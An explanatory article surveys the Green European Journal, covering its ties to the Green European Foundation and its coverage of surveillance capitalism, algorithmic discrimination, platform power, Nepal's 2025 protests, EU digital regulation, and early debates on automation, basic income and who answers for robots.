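# The Green European Journal on Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Surveillance

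## What is the Green European Journal, and what has it published on AI and digital power?

The Green European Journal is a political ecology magazine, available in print and online. The Green European Foundation (GEF), the political foundation linked to the European Greens, has published it since 2012, and the magazine's small editorial team works in Brussels. Political ecology is the study of environmental problems as questions of who holds power and who bears the burdens. Greens also use the term for Green politics itself. For example, a 2020 interview in Spanish on "ecología política" discusses why environmental awareness in Spain has not turned into votes for Green parties. The first meaning helps explain why the magazine writes about technology, since the same questions about power and burdens apply to data centres as to coal mines.

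According to the mission statement on its *About the Journal* page, the Green European Journal stands for "an open, sustainable, just and feminist Europe" and aims to help ideas cross cultural and political borders. The magazine describes itself as working amid rapid technological change, social and ecological crisis, and attacks on democracy.

The Green European Journal's first edition came out in March 2012, during the eurozone crisis, under editor-in-chief Benoît Lechat. It focused on European politics rather than technology. A German MP and a Greek MEP discussed what Europe could learn from Greece, and other pieces covered Hungary and the future of European democracy. The edition also quoted the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought Europe's national public debates were too closed to one another and that Germans, for instance, should be able to follow the most important discussions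 in Spain or Poland.

According to Eurozine's profile of the *Green European Journal*, the magazine prints two editions a year, publishes weekly online in English, offers selected translations in 28 languages and puts audio versions of some articles on a podcast called Green Wave. Eurozine, a network of more than 100 European cultural journals, is one of the magazine's partners. A 2024 copy of the partner list has 18 names. Several are party or foundation publications, such as Böll Thema, from the German Greens' foundation, and Green World, which goes to members of the British Greens. Others, including the Czech news site Deník Referendum and the cooperative news outlet Voxeurop, have no such tie.

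### The foundation, the party and the money

GEF owes its existence to a European Union scheme for political foundations. Under the regulation that set up the scheme, as the Green European Foundation explains in its account of its origins, every foundation must have an associated European political party, and its funding depends largely on the size of the corresponding group in the European Parliament. GEF began in 2008 as the foundation of the European Green Party and the Green group of MEPs. It has applied to the Parliament for a grant every year since then and has received one every year. The journal's publisher therefore stands to gain when Greens do well in European elections, and to lose when they do badly. The EU's official register, in the APPF's *Green European Foundation* entry, records the same party affiliation. (The APPF is the authority that registers European parties and foundations.)

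The Green European Foundation describes itself as "affiliated to, but independent from" the European Green Party, but its governing body has close party connections. In June 2025, the general assembly, which sets the foundation's direction and priorities, consisted of 20 national foundations as full members, 9 as observers, four nominees of the party and four of the Green group. All four of the group's nominees in the foundation's *Our Network* list are MEPs.

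The journal calls itself "editorially independent", but its *About the Journal* page does not define the phrase. The most useful evidence of what it means is a job advertisement from late 2023, the Green European Foundation's *Call for Editor-in-Chief for the Green European Journal*. It puts the editor in charge of the editorial line, the commissioning of articles, the themes of the print editions and the budget, and gives neither the party nor the foundation's management a veto over what appears.

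But the foundation chooses the editor and pays the salary. It also requires "adherence to GEF's mission", expects the editor to look for "synergies" with its other work, and makes the editor responsible for the journal's "political identity". Applications for the job went to GEF's director, Laurent Standaert, who was the journal's editor-in-chief in 2019. The current editor-in-chief is Alessio Giussani, previously a contributing editor at Eurozine and a freelance journalist in Athens.

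Six of the eight editorial board members listed on the Green European Journal's *Editorial Team* page have held a post in a Green or allied party or advised its MEPs. Natalie Bennett led the Green Party of England and Wales, Adam Ostolski co-chaired the Polish Greens, and Rosa Martínez was co-spokesperson of the Spanish party EQUO before becoming a secretary of state in Spain's government.

The journal's editorial independence is best understood as the editor's freedom to choose and shape articles within a Green political project. It offers some protection against an MEP who dislikes a piece, but it does not make the journal neutral or institutionally separate from GEF. The journal's agreement with Green policy is therefore not outside confirmation of that policy.

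The journal publishes a wider range of opinion than its ownership might suggest. In March 2012 it set the growth critic Reinhard Loske against Ralf Fücks, who favoured green growth. Its later interviewees include the EU's liberal competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, and the Luxembourg Socialist MEP Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who spoke in 2018 about technology and jobs. On technology, though, the range doesn't seem to include the industry's largest companies. Nobody in the dated list of interviews from 2012 to 2025 is identified as speaking for Google, Facebook or OpenAI.

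### The journal and the foundation's own work on technology

The Green European Foundation (GEF) also runs training courses, research projects and conferences. Some cover the same subjects as the journal, so the foundation and the journal are easy to confuse. GEF scheduled a plenary session called "System Reset: Technology for a Democratic Europe" for 25 April 2026. In the programme, the foundation describes a Europe exposed to "the blackmail of billionaires and foreign autocrats" and proposes to go beyond both techno-optimism and "purely defensive regulation". It also asks how Europe could design technology for participation instead of surveillance, and for resilience instead of dependency.

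Four speakers were scheduled. Frank Karlitschek runs Nextcloud, a company that makes open-source software as an alternative to the big cloud services. Shannon Vallor is a philosopher of AI at the University of Edinburgh and a former AI ethicist at Google. Renata Ávila Pinto heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data. Cyrielle Chatelain leads the Green group in the French National Assembly, where she had started a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies.

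None of this is journal content. The programme text has no named author and gives GEF's own framing of the issue, while journal articles are signed by people who can answer for them. The plenary's moderator, the Brussels journalist Seden Anlar, had also written for the journal on AI and culture less than five months earlier, but that article is evidence of Anlar's views, while the programme is evidence of GEF's.

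### The coverage from 2013 to 2026

A few technical terms recur throughout the coverage. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions that turns an input, such as a person's search history, into an output, such as a choice of advertisements. Machine learning is a way of building software in which the program derives its rules from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A platform is an online service, such as a social network or an app store, that lets others communicate or trade on its owner's terms. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, and it needs a lot of electricity and often water for cooling.

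The Green European Journal's coverage of AI and digital power began with surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden to reveal PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained users' data from large internet companies. The journal's *Surveillance* page has a response by Thorsten Wetzling from later that month. Privacy and digital rights remained the main concern until 2016, when the journal ran an interview on what technology could do for civil liberties after Snowden.

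In 2017 and 2018, the Green European Journal's interviews turned to robots, algorithms and work. Its *Interview* list has three pieces on robots and AI from the last week of October 2017 and eight on work and taxation dated 17 May 2018. In 2019 and 2020, it more often interviewed theorists who offered an account of the whole system. Since 2024, the journal has treated AI as a separate subject. Its AI listing has nine pieces dated between April 2024 and January 2026, on topics ranging from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to data centres in Spain and the future of reading.

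The table is a selection. Its dates are for the English versions and come from the journal's subject and author pages, including the *AI Race* page for the articles by Marcellesi and Hao. Translations can carry much later dates. For example, the Braidotti interview of March 2019 came out in Polish that October.

| Date | Author or interviewee | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2013 | Thorsten Wetzling | No Such Thing as Internet Freedom, Says Your Virtual Landlord | The PRISM revelations |
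| 1 May 2014 | Jan Philipp Albrecht, German Green MEP (interview) | Green Victories for Digital Rights | Digital rights in the European Parliament |
| 30 October 2017 | Tiffany Blandin, journalist (interview) | Job-Robbing Robots | Robots, AI and employment |
| 17 May 2018 | Antonio Casilli, sociologist (interview) | Earn Money Online: The Politics of Microwork and Machines | Small paid tasks online |
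| 13 March 2019 | Rosi Braidotti, philosopher (interview) | Rebooting Humanity: Blueprints for 2049 | Technology, inequality and being human |
| 25 July 2019 | Shoshana Zuboff, Harvard professor emerita (interview) | Resisting Surveillance | Surveillance capitalism |
| 27 March 2020 | Antoinette Rouvroy, legal philosopher (interview) | Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics | Government by data |
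| 13 January 2022 | Konrad Bleyer-Simon, media scholar | Why the EU Needs to Rethink its Approach to Technology | EU policy and geopolitics |
| 1 February 2023 | Alessio Giussani, journalist | Greek Watergate: Behind the Predator Spyware Scandal | State surveillance in Greece |
| 31 January 2024 | Cory Doctorow, writer and activist (interview) | How to Take Back the Internet | Repairing the internet |
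| 11 February 2025 | Florent Marcellesi, Spanish Green politician | Is a Green and Just AI Possible? | AI, society and the environment |
| 12 June 2025 | Paris Marx, technology critic (interview) | Glimpses Into Another Tech | Control of digital infrastructure |
| 1 December 2025 | Seden Anlar, journalist | Scraping the Sacred: Big Tech's New Cultural Colonialism | AI and culture |
| 9 July 2026 | Karen Hao, journalist (interview) | Toppling the AI Empire | The power of AI companies |

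### Who writes, who asks and who answers

Konrad Bleyer-Simon is the journal's most frequent contributor on technology. He is a research associate at the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a former deputy editor of the journal and now a member of its board. The Green European Journal's *Konrad Bleyer-Simon* page lists three articles of his from 2022 on EU technology policy, the transport schemes of technology billionaires and the case for a different internet. He then conducted the interviews with Doctorow and Marx. His pieces give the platform coverage much of its continuity.

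The editors-in-chief have also contributed to this coverage. Standaert interviewed Braidotti. The Green European Journal's *Alessio Giussani* page lists Giussani's 2023 reporting on spyware in Greece and his 2026 interview with Hao.

Green politicians appear in the journal as both interviewees and authors. Marcellesi was interviewed in 2016, shortly before he became an MEP, and wrote an article on AI in 2025. Julia Reda, a Pirate Party MEP, gave interviews on the digital commons in 2016 and on copyright reform in 2018. Politicians like these have usually voted or campaigned on the laws they discuss, so they know the detail and have a record to defend. The academics and journalists are under less pressure to defend a record, though several, including Zuboff and Hao, were discussing the arguments of their own books.

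Many of the Green European Journal's AI pieces are interviews, especially the early ones. Of the eight oldest pieces in its AI listing, six also appear in its list of interviews. Another, a "Green Observatory" on robotics and AI, reports what experts and politicians around Europe said about the debate in their countries and the local Green party's position. The journal may since have moved towards essays, as none of its eight AI pieces from April 2024 to December 2025 is in the interview list, although that list has gaps (it leaves out the Doctorow interview).

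Many of these pieces are interviews, so a quotation may come from the editors, the interviewer or the person interviewed. In *Toppling the AI Empire*, Giussani's interview with Hao, the phrase "techno-authoritarian race" comes from the unsigned introduction, so it belongs to the editors. Giussani warns about "a surveillance-based, oligarchic business model" in a question about EU policy, and Hao compares the AI industry to an empire. Interviewers may also ask questions that don't express their own views. Olaf Bruns began with "Let me be naïve" when he asked Zuboff why anyone should fear companies that were not after his bank details, so it would be a mistake to quote the question as his opinion.

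Bruns's interview also first appeared elsewhere. The Progressive Post, the magazine of the European social democrats' foundation, published it in spring 2019, when Bruns was its deputy editor-in-chief. The Green European Journal ran it on 25 July. The Maltese partner site Isles of the Left republished it that October as Bruns and Zuboff (2019), in *Resisting Surveillance*, with a note that it had originally appeared on the Green European Journal's website. In the Progressive Post's version, Zuboff and Bruns, in *Resisting surveillance*, one question refers to "the run-up to the European elections", which took place that May. The later version omits the phrase. The journal's best-known piece on surveillance is thus a social democratic editor's interview with an American academic, and its publication in a Green magazine shows only that the editors thought it worth their readers' time.

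## Who holds power over data and platforms, according to its authors?

The journal's coverage first focused on the state's power over data. Thorsten Wetzling, a researcher on the governance of intelligence services, responded to the PRISM revelations in June 2013. The Green European Journal summarised his article as arguing that keeping "governmental invasion of our private information" to a minimum would take a broad public debate and a continuous campaign, and that PRISM might be the tipping point.

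PRISM drew on data that internet companies had collected for their own purposes, so restraining intelligence agencies would have left those collections in place. A summary on the Green European Journal's *Technology* page describes one article as about big data, surveillance politics and "what we learned from Snowden". In another piece for the journal, the Dutch internet pioneer Marleen Stikker told Erica Meijers and Socrates Schouten that big data is a collective term for everything that people have turned into data. The record of one bus journey reveals little, but combined with many other records it can help to reveal patterns and support predictions.

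### How behaviour becomes a product

Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism is about the sale of such predictions. As Bruns and Zuboff describe the process in the 2019 interview, a company first claims part of people's private experience, such as what they search for or how they heat their homes, and records it as behavioural data. Software then finds patterns in the data and uses them to forecast what people will do. The company sells these "prediction products" to other businesses that have a stake in what people do next. An advertiser, for instance, will pay more to reach someone who is likely to click.

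Zuboff says that Google invented surveillance capitalism in 2001, when it needed to make money quickly from its search engine. Facebook followed, then most technology start-ups, and later insurers, carmakers, and companies in health and education.

She doesn't blame the technology itself. In the early 2000s, engineers at Georgia Tech designed an "aware home" full of sensors, much like today's smart homes. Its data went only to the people living there. By 2017, similar devices were part of a business that sold the data they collected. University of London researchers had found by then that a careful buyer of a single Nest thermostat, a Google product, would need to review at least a thousand privacy contracts, because the data flowed on to other companies.

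Zuboff thinks this harms democracy partly because the companies know a great deal about citizens, who know almost nothing about them. Until recently, the companies also operated largely outside democratic oversight. In her view, Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in election campaigns, applied the same methods for political clients that the platforms use every day for commercial ones. She worries most about moral autonomy, because people whose surroundings constantly prod and reward them may gradually lose the habit of deciding for themselves.

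Her main evidence for the last point is a pair of Facebook experiments, one on voting and one on users' moods, which she calls successful. Both found only small effects. In the mood study, people who saw fewer positive posts reduced the share of positive words in their own posts by about a tenth of a percentage point. This shows that a platform can influence people without their noticing, which is worrying at Facebook's scale, but the influence is far too weak to call control.

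### Is it new, and is it theft?

Rob Lucas, reviewing Zuboff's career in the New Left Review, agrees that "surveillance capitalism" describes something real but objects to the economics. In her book, Zuboff describes companies as dispossessing people of a "behavioural surplus", meaning the data left over after a company has used what it needs to improve its service. Lucas replies that data does not run out. If someone watches me and takes notes, my behaviour is still mine. Since the same click can both improve a search engine and help target an advert, there is also no clear point at which the surplus begins.

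He also doubts that surveillance capitalism could be the dominant form of capitalism. Google and Facebook earned almost all their revenue from advertising, which is a cost to the companies that buy it, so the two firms' profits depend on the profits of other companies. He doesn't think perfect prediction would be worth pursuing either. If two carmakers each bought a guaranteed sale to a household that could afford only one car, at least one of the guarantees would fail.

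Lucas's most important objection for the journal is that Zuboff treats the state as a passive body that sometimes follows business and needs better laws. Governments drove much of the development of computing, and private data collection has long had links to intelligence work. In the 1970s the American company TRW, which had close ties to the CIA, held data on tens of millions of consumers to sell to lenders. Lucas worries less about creepy adverts than about someone using the same data to track protesters or manipulate elections.

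The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh accepts more of Zuboff's description but explains the exchange differently. In *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), he compares users to workers as Karl Marx described them. Workers need a wage and can get one only by selling their labour to someone who owns a factory. Users need a social life and increasingly need the large platforms to have one, so they hand over data in return for access. On this view, the transfer is an exploitative sale rather than a robbery. Users have little choice, and the company profits at some cost to them, even if they would be worse off without the service.

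Venkatesh also argues that these companies' users are more like producers than shoppers, because data makes money only once a company has turned it into something to sell. He rejects the simpler view that the companies are just monopolists overcharging their customers, like the owner of the only grocery in town, because the grocer's high prices bring in cash directly.

Much of Zuboff's case still holds despite these criticisms, because it doesn't require data to be property. In the interview, she compares arguments about data ownership to arguing over how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory, when the child shouldn't be there at all. Watching people without asking and using the results to influence them would be objectionable even if nobody lost anything they owned. Venkatesh's "sale" also looks odd when the seller would have to study a thousand contracts to learn the terms.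 He answers that most users know they are giving up something of value, even if they don't know how it is used, just as many factory workers don't know what their component is for.

Her claim to have found a new and dominant stage of capitalism is weaker. Her best reply to Lucas would be to point to insurers that set premiums by tracking drivers, since they profit from prediction without selling adverts. But the interview contains no estimate of how much of the economy works that way.

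### Who gets sorted, and how

Zuboff and her critics mostly write about users in general. Jędrzej Niklas, of the London School of Economics, focused more on which users are harmed. He told Kozek (2018) in *Technology is No Guarantee of Equality* that algorithms sort people into groups based on human assumptions. The harm often falls on poorer people, ethnic minorities and women. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, similarly defines algorithmic discrimination as automated results that systematically disadvantage particular groups because of data, design choices and past inequality, not just technical errors.

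Niklas's clearest example is St George's, a British medical school that built its admissions algorithm from historical data. Earlier selectors had favoured men, and the algorithm disproportionately screened out women and people with non-European names. Nobody had to intend this, because the programmers had copied the old decisions into what they wanted to be an objective measure.

A second case came from the American news organisation ProPublica, which examined a questionnaire used to predict whether criminal suspects would reoffend. Its questions covered relatives' offences, drug use and neighbourhood. In a segregated country with unequal rates of imprisonment, such answers can stand in for race. Niklas said that the system discriminated against black and Hispanic people. Its maker disputed this, saying that a given score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. Both sides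 could be right about the numbers. If two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for each will generally flag more harmless people in the group with the higher rate. Deciding which kind of fairness matters more is a political choice, which rather supports Niklas's view that societies shouldn't leave algorithms to "the IT people".

Kozek also drew examples from him about advertising. Facebook let advertisers hide rental adverts from particular ethnic groups, and Polish companies used social media to find pensioners and poorer people for dubious financial products. In these cases, the targeting Zuboff describes caused harm by working as intended.

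Niklas also mentions Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused 20,000 people of benefit fraud, and a well-regarded teacher in Washington DC who lost her job over a bad algorithmic score even after a "system error" was discovered. These cases are better evidence of unaccountable power than of discrimination, since he doesn't show that either system treated one group worse than another. Similarly, a system in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles that affected the job offers they got, and it took a civil society group to find out how.

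### How the internet acquired its owners

*Another Internet Is Possible* (Bleyer-Simon, 2022) describes how a few companies came to run the places where people talk, shop and look for work. It is a review of *Internet for the People* by the American technology journalist Ben Tarnoff. The early internet was a public project. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for it in the 1960s and 1970s and required researchers to share their code. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation built a national network that carried traffic between smaller ones.

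In 1995 the foundation shut down its backbone, the main set of data routes, and left the job to private companies. Tarnoff said in the Review of Democracy's *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?* (2022) that it did so with "no conditions, no compensation, no rules". The foundation planned to create competition, but few companies could afford to run a backbone, and five telecommunications firms took over.

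The next step was to make money from what people did online. Tarnoff's early example is eBay, whose users rated one another and gave advice for free. Each new user made the site more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect, and the owner kept the profits. Google and Facebook collected much more data. Tarnoff prefers to call such sites online shopping malls, because "platform" suggests a neutral public space.

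Bleyer-Simon applies the argument to Europe, where telecoms companies found fibre-optic cables more profitable in cities than in the countryside. The European Commission estimated that 60 per cent of rural households in the EU had high-speed internet, compared with 86 per cent of all households. Tarnoff's history also gives Lucas some support, because the American state took an active part by building the network and then deciding to give it away.

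By 2024 the journal was also covering the owners' politics. Drew Mitnick's October 2024 article, as summarised on the Green European Journal's *Silicon Valley* page, urged the US and the EU to counter "an increasingly extreme right-wing tech elite". The evidence for a general shift was mixed at the time. During the 2024 campaign, the New York Review of Books pointed out that eight of the Biden campaign's top twenty contributors had come from Silicon Valley, and judged that Trumpism was still a minority tendency among the industry's elite. The warning looked stronger by January 2025, when several technology chief executives attended Donald Trump's second inauguration, though they may only have wanted to be on good terms with the president. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) notes that 70 to 80 per cent of Silicon Valley's donations had gone to Democrats since the turn of the millennium.

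In *Glimpses Into Another Tech* (Bleyer-Simon and Marx, 2025), the technology critic Paris Marx argues that technology billionaires want to avoid regulation, taxes and antitrust cases, and that once governments began to threaten their business, they turned to the far right for a political programme that would protect it. This explanation fits both periods fairly well. If it's correct, they will stay loyal to the far right only while it protects their business.

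Marx is less careful elsewhere. He says it was "always a lie" that the industry's leaders supported free speech, which lumps together many people over several decades. He also says that private companies have enabled "probably the most comprehensive surveillance apparatus in history", without comparing it in any detail with China's. His account of how the system works is more persuasive. Companies collected as much data as possible to make money, and intelligence agencies then used it, much as they had under PRISM.

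### Nepal, where the platforms helped bring down a government

Samik Kharel's *Online Against an Offline State* (June 2026) doesn't fit neatly with any of this. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, for failing to register, pay taxes and open local offices. TikTok had complied and stayed online. Young Nepalis, already angry about corruption, got around the block with software that disguises a user's location and planned a protest on Discord, a banned chat service built for gamers.

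On 8 September the police shot at the crowd and 19 people died. Protesters burned the parliament the next day, and the prime minister resigned. Carnegie Endowment's *From Streets to Discord* (2025) gives the same early death toll. Four days into the crisis, Kharel (2025) put the toll at at least 51 in *Lessons from Nepal on the High Cost of Controlling Online Expression*.

The American platforms were useful to the protesters because Nepal's government didn't control them. Officially, the ban was meant to make foreign companies obey Nepal's laws and pay its taxes, which critics of Big Tech often ask states to do. Even someone who supports such rules can see how easily a government can use them to silence people.

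Kharel doesn't treat the platforms as liberators either. TikTok's recommendation algorithm spread videos of politicians' children beside luxury cars, which fed the anger. Then, he reports, protest footage began to disappear. He adds that TikTok removed 2.82 million videos in Nepal between July and September 2025. That total covers removals of every kind, so it doesn't show how much protest footage the company took down. On Discord, by contrast, the volunteer moderators could not keep up after the killings, when users posted instructions for petrol bombs and asked for ministers' home addresses.

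Users of the server then voted on an interim prime minister. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won 3,833 of 7,713 votes, which Kharel describes as more than half, though it is slightly less. Nepal has nearly 19 million registered voters, so about one in 2,500 took part. Half the population has no internet access. Kharel concludes that one elite had replaced another, and that the new one consisted of people with smartphones and the skill to use them. Ownership of a platform therefore can't fully explain who holds power, since Nepal might have had the same problem if the users had owned the server.

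### Rules, break-ups or public ownership?

The authors disagree most about what to do. Zuboff told Bruns that people who learn how surveillance capitalism works reject it and will then demand laws that ban its mechanisms outright, building on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. But Venkatesh studied the subject closely and still kept his social media accounts, because he couldn't manage without them. He therefore expects rules based on consent to fail, since users would simply agree. He thinks a law letting people refuse data collection without losing the service would do far more.

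Niklas also wanted to use the GDPR, but to fight discrimination. Companies would have to check for it when they assessed the risks of processing data. He doubted that a single new regulator could understand every use of algorithms, and would rather have courts, auditors and human rights bodies learn to work together. Publishing an algorithm's code would help only if someone had the skill to examine it.

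Support for breaking up the largest companies is limited. Tarnoff fears that more competitors would mean what Bleyer-Simon calls a "surveillance war", with each company trying to extract more data than the next. He would use some antitrust measures, but mainly to make room for small, connected networks run by their members, such as Mastodon. Bleyer-Simon likes the idea but admits that it lacks political momentum. Marx objects that most people find decentralised services too difficult. He would have governments set up public institutions for digital services, as they once did for broadcasting and the post, and restrain the largest companies much more tightly.

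However, Marx doesn't address an obvious risk of a public network in the interview. Governments ran PRISM and imposed the Nepali ban, so anyone proposing a state-run social network needs to explain what would keep the security services out. Organising by users avoids that problem but has others. Venkatesh discusses "data unions", which could bargain with platforms or call strikes. But he thinks they would at best win better terms, and paying people for their data might favour the rich, whose data is worth more to advertisers.

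Regulation is the one remedy Europe has tried at scale. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online services to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to reduce the risks they create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), from the same year, limits how the most powerful companies may treat rivals and users. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either let it combine their data for advertising or pay a subscription. That December, X received the first DSA fine, €120 million, partly for misleading users with its blue ticks. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, broke the DSA.

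Marx had complained in June 2025 that EU rules made only "tweaks around the edges", such as a choice of browser. The Meta decision went further. Venkatesh expected people to accept bargains like "consent or pay", but the Commission ruled that this one didn't let them consent freely. Meta then committed to letting EU users choose, from January 2026, to share less data and see adverts that are less personalised. But the fine was less than 0.2 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, and none of these decisions changed who owns a platform. Bleyer-Simon wrote in 2022 that laws like the DSA were "not game changers". He has been right about ownership so far, though the Meta case suggests that regulators can do more about the terms of data collection than he expected.

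## What did its authors expect AI to do to work and human control?

In 2017 and 2018 the Green European Journal's pieces on robots and AI were mostly about the worries that machines would take people's jobs and that nobody was making sure people stayed in charge. Henning Meyer's article on the digital revolution came out on 11 July 2017, according to the journal's *Automation* page. An interview with Jan Philipp Albrecht, then a German Green MEP, followed on 26 October and a survey of Green parties a day later, according to the journal's *Jan Philipp Albrecht* page. An interview with the French journalist Tiffany Blandin came out a few days after that. These pieces appeared about five years before ChatGPT, and "AI" in them usually means industrial robots, self-driving cars, or software that recognises speech and images.

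### A third of all jobs?

Albrecht told the Green European Journal that, according to studies he didn't name, around a third of today's jobs could be gone by 2030, and eventually almost half. He expected the change to upset the labour market, welfare systems and people's idea of what work is for.

Blandin had just published a book called *Un monde sans travail?* (A world without work?). In *Job-Robbing Robots*, she told Joyeux that people had been hearing for decades about robots replacing factory workers, but that the same was now about to happen in offices. Deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses large networks of simple calculating units, had made software good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. She expected such software to take over appointments, minutes, database analysis, simple texts and much of customer service.

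Blandin cited estimates that machines could do between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs in the short term. She credited the higher figure to the consultancy McKinsey, though it is better known as Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate for American jobs. Albrecht spoke instead of jobs lost. The two can differ because an employer may not find a machine worth paying for until decades after it becomes able to do the job.

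Estimates for a single country could differ just as widely. The Green European Journal's Green Observatory survey of 11 countries included two for Hungary. The economy minister had spoken of 350,000 to 400,000 jobs out of 4 million, or about a tenth, while the World Bank thought automation could threaten up to 55 per cent.

Blandin doubted that new jobs would make up for the old ones. She cited the rise in the number of people registered with the French job centre, from 4.2 million to more than 6 million in 20 years. But by her own account, deep learning only took off in the early 2010s, so it can't explain much of that rise. She was more convincing on the quality of new work. Freelancers have no minimum wage, and on one French website for writers, dozens of people were already competing for badly paid assignments.

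Meyer, who edits the online magazine Social Europe, was more cautious. Asked whether robots would take over most work, he answered, "We simply do not know". He described five "filters" between what technology can do and what happens in real life. Ethical limits can stop some research altogether. Social resistance can delay a technology or change the rules for it, as it did with Uber. Companies that give workers a say may automate differently from those that answer only to shareholders. The law may not be ready, as with self-driving cars. And sometimes a better machine doesn't make people much more productive.

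The evidence on robots supports Meyer's caution more than Albrecht's forecast. Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, studied how workers in 16 European countries moved in and out of jobs between 1998 and 2017. Exposure to robots slightly reduced the rate at which people left or lost jobs and slightly increased the rate at which they found them. Brookings, an American think tank, cites gloomier results. In a study of six European countries, one robot could displace 3.4 workers, and in a similar American study the figure was 6.2. A displaced worker may find another job, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the 2022 study.

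Industrial robots are a poor guide to Blandin's prediction about offices, and a study that stops in 2017 can't test a forecast made that year. As of December 2026, AI can do work well beyond taking minutes. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

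It also weakens Meyer's last filter. He argued, using an example from the economist David Autor, that vastly faster computers had not made people write any faster, because the writer was the bottleneck. Software that drafts text removes much of that bottleneck. The writer may still keep the job, since an employer can use the saved time to get more done. Blandin was right about the kind of task that software would be able to do. Albrecht's forecast still has more than three years to run, and the history of robots offers little support for it.

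### Basic income, robot taxes or guaranteed jobs

Few Green parties had a settled policy on any of this in 2017. The table shows what the contributors to the survey reported.

| Country | Green position on robots, AI and work in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Robots and AI absent from a 64-page election manifesto |
| Belgium | Basic income, a right to lifelong training, and help for small businesses to automate instead of a robot tax |
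| Czech Republic | Shorter working week, robot tax and unconditional basic income |
| Finland | Basic income as a "national dividend" from technology |
| France | No official position |
| Germany | Still working one out, with debates on ethics at party congresses |
| Hungary | One small Green party for a Europe-wide robot tax to support and retrain workers; the larger one silent |
| Netherlands | Only beginning to discuss the issue |
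| Poland | Basic income and a 30-hour working week |
| Romania | Concern about jobs, but a preference for leaving the rules to the EU |
| Spain | No official position; a Green MP in a parliamentary working group |

Basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, was the most common proposal. It wasn't always a response to robots, and to some extent the parties were applying policies they already liked to a new problem. Adam Ostolski, who wrote the Polish entry, said that Polish Greens wanted basic income mainly for social justice and sustainability, with robots "playing the second fiddle". The Finnish contributor likewise traced his party's position to its traditional ideology.

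They disagreed about taxing robots, and so did others on the left. In Spain, one of the two largest trade unions supported a tax while the other feared that it would penalise companies for modernising. Blandin explained that many politicians dismissed the idea because a country that was alone in taxing robots would make its own companies less competitive. The Hungarian proposal for a European tax addresses competition within Europe but not from outside it.

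Meyer opposed basic income. He argued that people get more than money from work, including self-esteem and a structure to their day, and that those who stay out of work for long find it hard to return. Supporters often say that anyone who wants more than the basic amount can work a few days a week, but Meyer replied that this is no help if there are too few jobs. He also thought it wasteful to pay everyone to reach those who had lost work, and foresaw disputes over when migrants would qualify.

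He proposed instead to share out the remaining work and have the state guarantee a paid activity, for instance in health, care or local sport, to people who lost their jobs. Taxes might not raise enough for this, so he wanted more people to own the machines, through employee shareholdings and public investment funds. Pieter Pekelharing, who wrote the survey's Dutch entry, asked the same question as Meyer, "Who owns the robots?"

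Some of Meyer's case depends on the kind of basic income he has in mind. He said that plans to fund it usually involve flat taxes and abolishing public welfare, but the Belgian Greens wanted it alongside more spending on education and a right to training. His worry about a permanent underclass is harder to answer, and Blandin shared it. She considered basic income the most serious first step available, but feared a society in which shareholders and technology workers did very well and everyone else got just enough to keep spending and not revolt.

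The same arguments came up at the Green Salon, a private discussion that the Green European Foundation held at the Café Landtmann in Vienna on 12 February 2018. Its *Green Salon Report* (2018) doesn't name the speakers. A robotics company's representative said that robots mostly took over harmful jobs and that new professions would appear. Many of the politicians and social scientists doubted that this would happen as it had after earlier industrial revolutions. One politician didn't mind the decline of industrial work, because it might also weaken society's attachment to growth. An Austrian Green expected problems as long as people had to work to count as valuable citizens, and some participants wanted more recognition for unpaid care.

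### Who answers for the machine?

Albrecht also worried about control. He said delivery robots were already moving around some European cities, but no EU country was really prepared for them. If a robot caused an accident, the law didn't settle whether the manufacturer, the company using the robot or the person it ran into would pay.

He wanted everyone developing such systems to assess their ethical, social and human rights consequences first, and a human always to be responsible for certain decisions made by machines. He also wanted someone to supervise what learning machines learned, because "they are like kids", and minimum security standards to stop a hacker from interfering with the brakes of a car at 100 kilometres an hour. These ideas came from ten recommendations by a working group of Green MEPs. A few months later, the foundation noted in its report on the Vienna meeting that not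 all Greens had endorsed them.

The interviewer asked Albrecht whether Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were a useful framework. In Asimov's science fiction, robots must protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Albrecht answered "Absolutely" and said the laws had been the starting point for the Green group's thinking. In his own version, a machine must not hurt or take control of anybody, and is never worth more than a human.

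This is hard to object to as a statement of values, but it isn't much help in controlling machines. Many of Asimov's stories are about robots that follow the laws and still cause trouble. A programmer also can't simply insert "don't hurt anybody" into software that learns its rules from examples. Albrecht's demand for a responsible human was more practical, since it puts the duty on someone a court can question.

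Albrecht didn't quite deny that Greens are technophobic. He said some Greens were optimistic about technology and others feared it, like everyone else, and neither side was right alone. The French entry in the survey described such a split between "low tech" supporters, who saw technology as a tool of the ruling class, and a large group who wanted to use it for the common good. Albrecht thought the disagreement could be useful because a party with both views could have the argument on behalf of society. He compared robots with nuclear and coal energy, which he said people should not have adopted without thinking about the consequences. He saw caution as a reason to start making rules early.

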